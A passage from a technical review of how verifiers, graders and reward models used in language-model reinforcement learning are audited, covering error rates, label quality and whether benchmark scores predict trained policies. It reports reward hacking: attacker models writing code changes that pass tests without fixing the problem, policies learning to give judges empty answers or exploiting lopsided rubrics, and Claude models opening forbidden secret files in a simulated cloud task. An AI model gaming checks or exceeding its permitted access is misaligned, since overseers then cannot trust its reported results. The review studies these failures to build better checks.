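and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from roughly 0.60 to 0.80. Halving its width would take about 800 labels.

The interval assumes the 200 outputs are independent. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 among a verifier's failures on eight answers to the same question, though question difficulty may explain part of it. With that much correlation, labelling eight answers to each of 25 questions would make the interval roughly 1.5 to 2 times as wide.

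The two error rates are more useful than a single accuracy figure. In this sample, 108 of the 124 accepted outputs (87%) are right. If the same verifier scored a policy that got only 20% of its answers right, and its error rates stayed the same, that share would fall to 53%.

Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) carried out a large audit of this kind in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*. Agents had produced spreadsheets, slides and other files for 24 investment-banking tasks, each with a *rubric*, a list of criteria the work must meet. Two practising bankers independently judged 2,464 criteria and agreed on 92.1% of them, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. The agents' work met 66.3% of the criteria by these judgements, so a verifier that always answered "met" would have the same accuracy while missing every fault.

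 The agents' files failed the other third, which left plenty of faults for comparing four verifiers, including the team's own, Gandalf:

| Verifier | Wrong verdicts, banking tasks | Wrong verdicts, personal-assistant tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Archipelago | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| AutoRubric | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 18.5% | 19.8% |

Judging by its scores on the banking tasks, Gandalf accepted about 13% of unmet criteria and rejected about 7% of met ones. Archipelago was a close second on banking and last on the personal-assistant tasks. It reads text extracted from files, which may not show whether an agent sent a message or booked an appointment. A verifier's error rate therefore applies only to the kind of work it was measured on. The audit covers one attempt per task, and Dücker and colleagues did not test whether a more accurate verifier trains a better agent.

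Gupta and Joshi collected measured error rates from many other studies. Checkers that compare answers by fixed rules mostly err by rejecting, and language models that act as judges mostly err by accepting, but there are exceptions:

| Verifier | Test material | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language-model verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
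| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Right answers and artificially corrupted ones | 2.0% | 39.2% |

Random samples often miss rare flaws. If 1% of wrong answers contain a phrase that the verifier always accepts, a sample of 80 wrong answers has a 45% chance of including none with that phrase.

### Rewriting a right answer

An auditor can test for false negatives without any human labels by rewriting a correct answer in a form that must also be correct. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers in mathematics, including some that changed the meaning and should fail. The audit covered four verifier configurations and counted rejections as errors only for forms that a verifier was supposed to handle:

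| Configuration | Equivalent answers accepted | Inputs that received a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| String comparison from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% |
| Text, number and algebra checks in sequence | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% |

The last two rows are settings of the same software library, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Most of their failures had little to do with mathematics. Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the setting for LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. Adding a full stop there could turn an accepted answer into a rejected one.

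The second column separates wrong verdicts from missing ones. The checks run in sequence were right about every equivalent answer they judged, but they crashed or gave no verdict on the rest. They also accepted whole-number answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more, because they allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. Their false-positive rate on off-by-one answers was 16.0% across all sizes of number, but this average doesn't show the sudden change at 10,000.

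About 40% of the reference answers were synthetic. Without them, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3% and the top two configurations swapped places, so the exact ranking depends on the mix of answers. The auditor also chose how much weight to give each rewrite, so these percentages do not estimate the error rate in training. For example, a policy that never ends an answer with a full stop is unaffected by a checker that rejects full stops.

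### Testing tests with wrong solutions

Auditors can check the tests used to grade code by submitting wrong programs and counting how many pass. Rajan (2026) did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model must fix a reported problem in real software, in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. A language model tried to write changes that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Rajan ran each passing change and the reference fix on the same 6 to 12 inputs, and counted a task as vulnerable if the two behaved differently.

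| Attacker | Vulnerable tasks | Vulnerable on an input that the problem report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing part of the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

These rates depend on the attacker as well as the tests, so anyone publishing them should name the attacker. They can be too low, because another attacker might succeed where this one failed. They can also be too high, because a change that behaves differently from the reference may still be a valid fix. The last column reduces that second problem by counting only inputs that the report mentions.

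The first version of the audit gave a rate of 28.6%, and later papers still quote figures between 25% and 28.5%. Rajan lowered the rate after finding that only the correct fix had passed on three of the 14 supposedly vulnerable tasks. In R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents, the corrected count of vulnerable tasks is two to four of 16, because the accepted changes may have been correct on two tasks.

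A weak test does harm only if a policy submits something that exploits the weakness. Rajan therefore also examined successful agent runs that developers had used to train a coding model. Of 873 changes that passed the tests but differed from the reference fix, 19.4% behaved differently on an input that the problem report described, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. In a newer training set, the share judged wrong was 2.3% of 384 rewarded attempts. Wrong solutions were therefore much rarer among rewarded attempts than the share of tasks open to a determined attacker might suggest.

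Rajan used a related method, corrupting the reference outputs of 40 scientific tasks by scaling, shuffling or adding noise, and found five graders that accepted clearly wrong results. An agent told to look for weaknesses in tasks from the same collection had passed none of the 61 it attempted. That attack tested for shortcuts an agent could take, while the corrupted outputs revealed tolerances that were too loose.

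### Scripted violations before release

Some requirements concern how an agent reaches a result. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must replace a leaked access key in a simulated cloud service without opening other services' secret files. Claude models opened a forbidden file in 11 of 24 attempts. A grader that checked only the final state would have missed this, but Ghosh's grader also checks a file-access log that the agent cannot alter.

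Before releasing a task, Ghosh runs a fixed set of scripts through its grader. Honest solutions must score 1 and scripted violations must score 0. The public tasks have four distinct honest solutions and 40 distinct violations, such as reporting a test that never ran. Most of the violating scripts also complete the job properly, so their score of 0 shows that the grader caught the violation itself. The honest solutions use different methods, which helps reveal a grader that accepts only one.

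The developer repairs the grader until every script gets the required score, so a perfect result on these scripts does not estimate a false-positive rate. Trial runs and a hostile review revealed at least four holes that the first scripts had missed, and honest work that had scored 0. Each led to a repair and a new test. In 127 later attempts at eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 took no shortcut that a grader rewarded, but only one of the tasks is public. Ghosh warns that a policy trained against the graders may find holes that ordinary attempts do not.

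An auditor can generate test cases automatically instead of writing each one. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) compares a verifier with a stricter one on generated answers before training begins. It treats a false-positive rate of zero as applying only to those answers. If the set contains no right answers, it reports no false-negative rate, because a rate of zero would wrongly suggest that the verifier had been tested on right answers and accepted them.

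Testing a judge only on ordinary samples can miss errors that adversarial cases reveal. Gupta and Joshi describe tests that gave language-model judges answers with no real content. The average false-positive rate was 6.0% for GPT-o1, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 80.6% for Llama-3-70B. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, explains that such cases matter most for a training reward because optimisation searches for outputs with high scores. A single rare region of wrong scores can therefore make the verifier unusable.

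### Changing one feature of an input

A *saliency map* shows which parts of an input most affect a model's output. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used one to examine a reward function learned for a simple grid world. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which was always in one of two corners. The learned reward closely matched the true reward on ordinary runs.

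The map suggested that the learned reward depended only on the picture after each move. The agent covered the goal square when it reached the goal, so the reward model might have learned to give 1 whenever no goal was visible. Michaud and colleagues tested this by editing the picture. With no goal, the learned reward was close to 1 when it should have been 0. With two goals, the reward for reaching one of them was close to 0 when it should have been 1.

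Yet policies trained on this faulty reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, even in a world with two goals. The learned reward was slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best choice. The fault would matter in a world with an object that removed all the goals, because that object would attract an agent trained on this reward. The method can therefore show what a reward responds to, but not whether a fault will change a policy's behaviour.

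*RewardExplainer* (2026) applies the same idea to reward models for text. A language model rewrites an answer to add or remove one suspected feature while changing as little else as possible. This is difficult because adding a polite opening, for example, also makes the answer longer. The developers therefore compare their rewrites with random edits and with rewrites by a model given only a simple instruction. Two models grade the quality of the rewrites on 50 pairs of answers, but one of the graders, GPT-5-mini, also wrote the rewrites.

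Researchers can also edit the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a model whose score is a sum over interpretable features. Changing one safety-related feature raised the scores of safety-related answers and left other scores largely unchanged. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for such analyses, leaves open whether a policy trained with a reward model edited to stop favouring long answers would still learn to write them.

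### Why a static audit ages

A static audit can go out of date because a policy's outputs keep changing during training. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much such differences can matter by having 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without an answer key. As a judge of mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it had accepted every right solution, its J would have been 0.68 on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions and 0.17 on Qwen3-32B's.

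This is probably because weaker models make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger ones build a consistent argument on an early error. The comparison used problems that every model had sometimes got wrong, so the difference wasn't simply due to the stronger model attempting harder ones. But the comparison was between different models rather than between stages of one policy's training. A verifier with an answer key may also do better.

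False negatives can also increase when developers move a policy on to harder problems. Gupta and Joshi report from the same study that verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. The verifiers often solved the problem themselves to check the solution against their own answer, which was more often wrong on hard problems.

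Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked a judge repeatedly during training. The judge, a language model, decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met each criterion in a rubric, and its verdicts supplied the reward. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria it had newly marked as met and calculated what share a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected, weighting the criteria by importance.

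| Verifier and subject | Wrongly accepted criteria in the static audit | Wrong share of newly accepted criteria during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise from 39% to 65% is the evidence of ageing. The jump from 10.3% to 39% does not show that the verifier got worse, because the two columns measure different things. The static figures are shares of all criteria, including those the answers actually met, so they are lower than the false-positive rate used to calculate J. Each setting had only one training run, but the pattern for medicine also appeared with two larger policies.

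Some audits stay accurate for longer. The static audit in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* predicted where training would reward failing programs, and the share of such programs did not grow. But a developer can't tell in advance whether a policy will find a weakness, which is the main reason to repeat an audit on the policy's current outputs. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, for example, a verifier with a lower initial error rate led to a worse policy.

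Repeated audits require many labels. Labelling 200 outputs every 25 steps of a 400-step run would take 3,200. Checking only newly accepted outputs takes fewer, but it gives the share of new rewards that are wrong, not the two error rates. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no labels, which compares how likely the policy is to write certain answers with and without the rubric in its instructions. This measure closely followed the panel's scores in all four runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and stopped improving at about the same time as they did. It can indicate when to look for a problem but not which verdicts are wrong.

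### Checking the audit's own labels

The labels and judges in an audit can be wrong too. If the experts in the example with 200 outputs mislabel 5% of both the right and the wrong outputs, independently of the verifier's mistakes, the apparent false-negative rate rises from 10% to 12%, the apparent false-positive rate rises from 20% to 25%, and J falls from 0.70 to 0.63. Independent label errors like these make a verifier look worse than it is, while mistakes that the experts share with the verifier make it look better.

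Rajan's attempt to repair weak tests shows how unreliable a model's judgement can be. A language model wrote new tests meant to reject the wrong solutions, but 61.9% of those tests failed on the reference fix. A second model judged that seven of eight vulnerable tasks were now repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The first version of the audit had relied on the second model's verdicts when it reported that the repairs succeeded.

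Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues chose three models from different developers and compared them with human graders. The models agreed with people about as well as people agree with one another, though they may still share weaknesses with the verifier under test. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar errors that their combined votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

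An audit can avoid further judgement when the answer is correct by construction, as in Xin's rewrites, or can be checked by running a program. Someone must still decide which rewrites count as equivalent and which inputs to run. For open-ended work, auditors can have people label a sample independently, measure their agreement, and resolve the differences, as the bankers did. Some error will remain in the labels, but the measured agreement helps readers judge how much.

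### Verifier errors and badly written criteria

A verifier can apply a criterion correctly and still reward the wrong thing. A proof checker, for example, can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Rajan found two training tasks whose tests checked only unrelated changes, so a program that ignored the reported problem earned full reward.

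Mahmoud and colleagues used two comparisons to separate verifier errors from faults in the rubric. In the first, they kept the rubric the same and replaced the training verifier with the panel. In the second, they compared the panel's judgments with and without the rubric. For the medical policy trained with the stronger verifier, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

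The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. This imbalance probably explains the result, though the researchers did not test that by training on a rebalanced rubric. A more accurate verifier would still have applied the same incomplete rubric.

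Criteria can also make a verifier too strict. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that rubrics written by language models often include requirements that the task never stated. Criteria that depend on one another can penalise a single mistake several times. An auditor who only checks whether the verifier followed the rubric would miss both problems.

*C2* (2026) measured how rubric quality affects a verifier that chooses the better of two answers. A Qwen3 verifier was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a poor one. GPT-5 had sorted the rubrics partly by how well they distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one, so some of the difference follows from that definition of quality. The result still shows that the verifier used the rubrics and that a poor one could be worse than none.

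### A reporting protocol

Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe their verifiers in enough detail for others to reproduce the errors. They recommend reporting the following:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Name, version, settings for extracting answers, and the share of outputs it can judge; the grader for the final evaluation, separately |
| Verifier errors | Both error rates, or J and its margin of error, measured on what the policy writes when training begins and again when it ends; whether errors are random or systematic; tests with hostile inputs for model-based verifiers; the share of invalid responses |
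| Training | A trusted reward beside the training reward; the best and final checkpoints; success with one attempt and with several; variation between runs |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; random-reward and format-reward baselines; tests newer than the model and a check for contamination; results for individual problems and categories |
| Rewards without reference answers | The accuracy of the rewards as well as of the substitute labels |
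| Data | Checks of the reference labels; removal of training examples that earned their reward by exploiting a flaw; published verdicts and code |

The row on rewards without reference answers covers methods that treat a policy's most common answer as correct. In one experiment, only 37% of these substitute labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. When the most common answer was wrong, most other wrong answers differed from it and so correctly received no reward. Auditing only the labels would have made the rewards look much less accurate than they were.

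For the audit of 200 outputs, a developer following the protocol would report the rates of 10% and 20%, the interval of 0.60 to 0.80, and the checkpoint that produced the outputs, then repeat the measurement at the end of training. Two measurements may be too few. Gupta and Joshi report that the policies that learned to give a judge empty answers settled on them within about 170 steps. A developer who repeated the audit only at the end would have paid for the rest of the run before discovering this.

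## Whether component scores predict the trained system

Component scores are useful for choosing a training signal only if higher-scoring signals also train better policies. Researchers have mostly studied this with reward models, because many are available and standard benchmarks exist to rank them.

### How benchmarks score reward models

A typical benchmark consists of prompts, each with one preferred answer and one or more worse ones. The reward model scores every answer and is correct on a prompt if the preferred answer gets the highest score. With two answers per prompt, random scoring would be correct half the time.

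*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses four answers for most prompts, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. This format is also harder because a reward model must rank the best answer above all three worse ones. A model that ranks 88% of pairs correctly would get only 0.88³ = 68% of these prompts right if its errors on the three pairs were independent.

The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. About 70% of the prompts come from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, so they don't overlap with the tests developers later run on trained policies. The source of the labels varies. For example, a program checks whether an answer followed a precise instruction, while two language models must agree on whether an answer is factually accurate.

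For questions with several right answers, the size of the scores matters as well as their order. Suppose the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, and a reward model gives red 9 points, violet 5 and brown 4. Both right answers score higher than the wrong one, but red is 4 points above violet, while violet is only 1 point above brown. Training on these scores would favour red over violet more strongly than violet over brown.

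An average over the six areas can hide a weakness. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the reward model that *Rufus-Air* reused, averages 78.4%. It scores 96.4% on staying on topic but only 50.0% on precise instructions.

### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues tested how well these scores predict best-of-N results. One language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each question from seven sets of tasks, and 113 reward models each picked one of the 16. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the accuracy of its picks was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

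This is a strong result, but best-of-N is very similar to the benchmark, since both involve picking the best of a fixed set of answers. The 113 reward models also ranged from weak to strong, so a developer choosing among a few good ones should expect a weaker relationship.

Benchmark scores correlated much more weakly with results from reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a common RL algorithm. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The weakest reward models tended to produce weaker policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. These policies roughly matched a comparable model trained directly on preference pairs, which scored 60.3. Some of the top-scoring reward models produced worse policies and often failed to improve the language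 model.

Malik and colleagues attribute these failures to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. Performance dropped sharply when the two were trained from different starting models, even if those models descended from the same base model. It also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in RL. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train a reward model from their own starting model, using the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, instead of reusing the high-scoring model itself.

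The policy and reward model don't strictly need to share a starting model, though. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained policies based on Qwen3 with a reward model based on the older Qwen2.5-72B. Their 8-billion-parameter policy improved from 70.0 to 90.1 on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests. They did use prompts familiar to the reward model, because RL on unfamiliar ones had often become unstable or collapsed.

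### Larger reward models

Wang and colleagues also compared reward models of four sizes, all based on Qwen2.5, by training the same 7-billion-parameter policy with each. On the original RewardBench, the four scored 92.0%, 93.2%, 93.6% and 95.2%, in order of size.

The policy trained with the largest reward model did best on Arena-Hard after scores were adjusted for answer length and formatting. It was also about 3% more accurate on AIME 2025 than the policy trained with the smallest, while results on code differed by less than 1%. The policy trained with the smallest reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers.

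The benchmark therefore identified the best reward model in this series, but its scores did not show that the smallest one would reward length. More generally, Wang and colleagues found that reward models with low scores usually produced poor policies, but the highest-scoring one did not necessarily produce the best policy. They suggest that the benchmark is nearly saturated, so small gains above 90% mean little. Random variation between training runs also makes the best reward model harder to identify.

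### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some reward models are language models that write an analysis of two answers before naming the better one. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had nearly the same accuracy on three benchmarks. A developer looking at those scores had little reason to prefer either.

Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy kept improving on tests of science, code, instruction following and general requests, but the RRM-32B policy's average score collapsed. Neither the judges' accuracy nor the training reward distinguished the two runs.

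The judges' written reasons did differ. In an illustration that Lai and colleagues give, someone says that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and the other is clinical. A judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because it uses bullet points. They call this *spurious correctness* and measure it as the share of right verdicts whose reasons miss the real difference between the answers:

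| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Spurious share, Qwen3-14B | Spurious share, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, split into pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

A judge that relies on bullet points can do well on a benchmark where better answers happen to use them. During RL, the policy can add bullet points to any answer, and the judge's verdicts no longer reflect quality. This is a plausible explanation for the collapse, but comparing two judges cannot establish it because they also differ in other ways. For example, Qwen3-14B comes from the same family as the policy.

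### Rewarding a judge for its reasons

Lai and colleagues provide better evidence in a controlled experiment. They trained copies of the same judge in two ways. One copy earned a reward for every right verdict. The other earned it only if a separate language model also found that its reasons matched a reference explanation. Each judge then trained a Qwen3-8B policy, which had averaged 53.9 on eight tests beforehand. The accuracy and spurious shares below are for HelpSteer3:

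| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious share | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for verdicts | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

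Rewarding the judge for its reasons, rather than for its verdicts alone, raised the policy's average score by a little over two points for both sizes of judge. For the larger judge, about two-thirds of this gain came from three tests of general conversation. But on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the policy trained with the smaller reason-checked judge scored 26.9, below the 30.3 with the verdict-only judge and the 32.0 before training.

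The measure of spurious correctness is uncertain. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations, then checked whether each judge's reasons matched them. For two of the three benchmarks, it was explaining a verdict it had been given. When Gemini-3-Pro was the judge being tested, its spurious share was 1.6% to 5.6%, the lowest of any model, perhaps partly because its reasons were compared with its own explanations. A judge may also have a valid reason that the reference omits.

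Lai and colleagues report that a policy's average score correlated only weakly with its judge's accuracy (0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark) but strongly with a stricter score that requires both a right verdict and matching reasons (0.92 to 0.96). These figures come from very few judges, four of which the researchers trained, and RRM-32B strongly affects the correlations. For the six judges in the table above, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Checking reasons therefore helped most by flagging the one judge that caused a collapse, since accuracy was already fairly informative for the others.

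### Errors that help a policy learn

Accuracy also treats every wrong ranking as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show mathematically that some reward errors do no harm and others speed up learning. The reason is that RL tends to reinforce answers the policy already gives often. In their simplest setting, training pushes each answer up or down by

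push = probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

The push changes the score from which the policy computes the answer's probability. Suppose that the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and a large number of bad answers have −1. The policy rarely gives the best answer at first. The table shows the initial pushes under the true reward and under a faulty reward that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1:

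| Answer | Initial probability | Push, true reward | Push, faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | +0.016 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 20% | +0.284 | −0.004 |
| All bad answers together | 79% | −0.300 | −0.016 |

The true reward pushes the policy towards the mediocre answer more than 17 times as strongly as towards the best one. If each bad answer is individually rare, the probability of the best answer has fallen to about 0.03% by the time the policy gives the mediocre one 98% of the time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, so updates become small and learning stalls. Under the faulty reward, only the best answer gets a positive push, so the policy moves towards it from the start.

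Shang and colleagues prove that the delay under the true reward can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at first. The proof assumes exact updates and answers that have nothing in common. Learning the mediocre answer may help the policy reach the best one if the two are similar.

Shang and colleagues found a similar effect in a real language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave one point only if the answer met both. When one constraint was much easier for the model at first, partial credit could teach it only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. In other cases partial credit worked as well or better, so the best reward depends on what the model can already do.

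### When an error is harmless

In the theory, two kinds of error usually make little difference. One is a wrong score that is still below the policy's average reward, because training discourages the answer anyway. This error does matter when the answer is actually the best one, because training should encourage it.

The other is a wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never gives. This can be consistent with the keyword experiments, in which a rare feature could spread through the policy's answers, because the guarantee covers only a limited amount of training. The longer the training, the lower the probability that counts as "almost never", and it falls exponentially. The simplest version of the theory also treats answers as unrelated, whereas a keyword can appear in many different answers and earn a reward in all of them.

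Reward model errors can also be harmful without leading to reward hacking. If a common bad answer gets a mediocre score, the policy may settle on it for a long time even though the best answer scores highest. A benchmark could count this case as a success because the reward model ranks the best answer first.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used the theory to modify the usual benchmark score. Ordinary accuracy counts a prompt as right if the preferred answer outscores all the others. *Harm-aware accuracy* counts it as right if

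highest score of a worse answer < the larger of (score of the preferred answer, policy's average score)

Suppose a reward model gives the preferred answer 2.0 and a worse one 2.5. This is an error under ordinary accuracy. Under harm-aware accuracy, it is also an error if the policy's own answers to that prompt score 1.0 on average, but not if they score 3.0, because training would then discourage the worse answer anyway. The same reward model can therefore have different scores for different policies. Harm-aware accuracy can be too lenient, since training would also discourage the preferred answer when the average is 3.0.

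To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, running every combination three times. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward. They compared each measure's ranking of the reward models with a ranking based on how much the language models improved.

Harm-aware accuracy usually gave a better rank correlation than ordinary accuracy, and choosing the reward model it ranked first usually lost less of the possible improvement. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to write did not consistently help. The results were similar when a GPT model replaced ArmoRM as the final judge, so the choice of judge probably does not explain the weak correlations. Shang and colleagues conclude that adjusting ranking accuracy may not be enough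 to evaluate reward models reliably.

### Agreement with a stronger verifier

Developers often choose a cheap verifier by checking how well it agrees with an expensive one. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues tested whether this agreement predicts how well the trained policy performs in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026). They screened 52 language models as verifiers, which decided whether answers met the criteria in a rubric. They then used 12 of these verifiers to train Qwen3 policies on medical questions, and used some of the 12 for legal and financial questions as well.

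Three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, supplied the reference verdicts and also scored the finished policies. The main measure of agreement was F1, here the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the criteria that the verifier marked as met were met according to the reference, and how many of the met criteria the verifier found. These are some of the results for the 8-billion-parameter policy on difficult medical questions:

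| Verifier used in training | Agreement (F1) | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| No training | | 0.16 |

The Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B verifiers had the same agreement, but training with Gemma 4 26B led to one of the best policies, while training with Qwen3 8B made the policy worse than it had been before. A developer who relied on agreement would have had no warning. The cause is unknown, but it was probably not just that Qwen3 8B was grading its own answers, because it also made policies with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters worse.

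The published figures for these questions give a correlation of about 0.8 between F1 and the policy's score across the 11 verifiers other than Qwen3 8B. Including Qwen3 8B lowers it to about 0.3. As with the judges in *R-Align*, a single collapse largely determines how predictive the component score appears, so a study without one could easily overstate the score's value.

Agreement was also less useful for choosing among reasonable verifiers. On the full set of financial questions, six of the eight verifiers had F1 values between 0.66 and 0.80, yet their policies all scored 0.45 or 0.46. A seventh, GPT oss 120B, had an F1 of 0.76, but its policy scored 0.38. Most results come from single training runs, so small gaps between policies may be due to chance.

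Plesner and colleagues emphasise the savings from using a cheaper verifier. Gemma 4 26B cost about $0.45 per 1,000 medical tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. On a 100-point scale, the policies trained with Gemma averaged only one point below the best available policy across all the tests. But the researchers chose this verifier after seeing the policies' scores, and they did not train a policy with any of the three reference models. The experiment shows that some cheap verifiers work well, but not how to identify them without first training policies with them.

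### A benchmark closer to its use

If general benchmarks are poor predictors because they test the wrong things, a benchmark built for a particular use should predict better. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces one for answers tailored to individual users. Each of its 2,830 questions has two answers of good general quality, but only one addresses what the user wanted. Human graders confirmed that the answers differed mainly in this respect. Even the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, picked the right answer at most 75.9% of the time in any of the three subject areas.

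Ma and colleagues then used six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO training, and compared the resulting rankings with those from their benchmark and from two earlier sets of personalised preferences:

| Benchmark | Rank correlation with best-of-N | Rank correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

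The correlations are weak and come from only six reward models, though Ma and colleagues describe the link as strong. A random ranking of six models would reach a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. The thousands of questions make each reward model's measured accuracy precise, but the correlation is still calculated from six models.

A closer link was also to be expected, because the final test used the same questions and user criteria as the benchmark. This match helps a developer who wants exactly this kind of answer, but it does not show that the benchmark would predict performance on other personalised tasks.

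### What makes a component score informative

A component score is most useful when it is measured on the kind of answers the policy will write. Most reward model benchmarks use answers from other language models, and even a sample from the starting policy can become unrepresentative during training. In Plesner and colleagues' legal and financial runs, the average answer the verifiers graded grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to 4,900, close to the limit. EPIC has the same weakness when its coverage distribution leaves out states that a trained agent will visit.

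A good score should also give more weight to errors that change what the policy learns. Harm-aware accuracy does this by comparing scores with the policy's average. The stricter score in *R-Align* counts a right verdict as a failure if the judge's reasons don't match a reference explanation, because a policy may learn to exploit the wrong reasons. Both scores improved on plain accuracy in their developers' tests. The *R-Align* score has more impressive results, but they are based on much less data, and it works only for judges that write out their reasons.

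Neither measure removes the need to compare component scores with the results of training. That comparison should use repeated runs and several unrelated signals, preferably including some known to fail. The final test also has to be sensitive to the quality that matters. For example, best-of-8 and ProcessBench ranked three step-level reward models in opposite orders, so the final answers were a poor guide to how well the models checked steps.

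For a developer choosing a training signal today, a benchmark is most useful for ruling out the weakest candidates. Short training runs, scored by something other than the training signal, can then help choose among the rest. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, training an 8-billion-parameter policy took about 24 GPU-hours, so trying three verifiers would take about 72. Those runs would have revealed the problem with Qwen3 8B, though a short run can still miss a flaw that the policy starts to exploit later.

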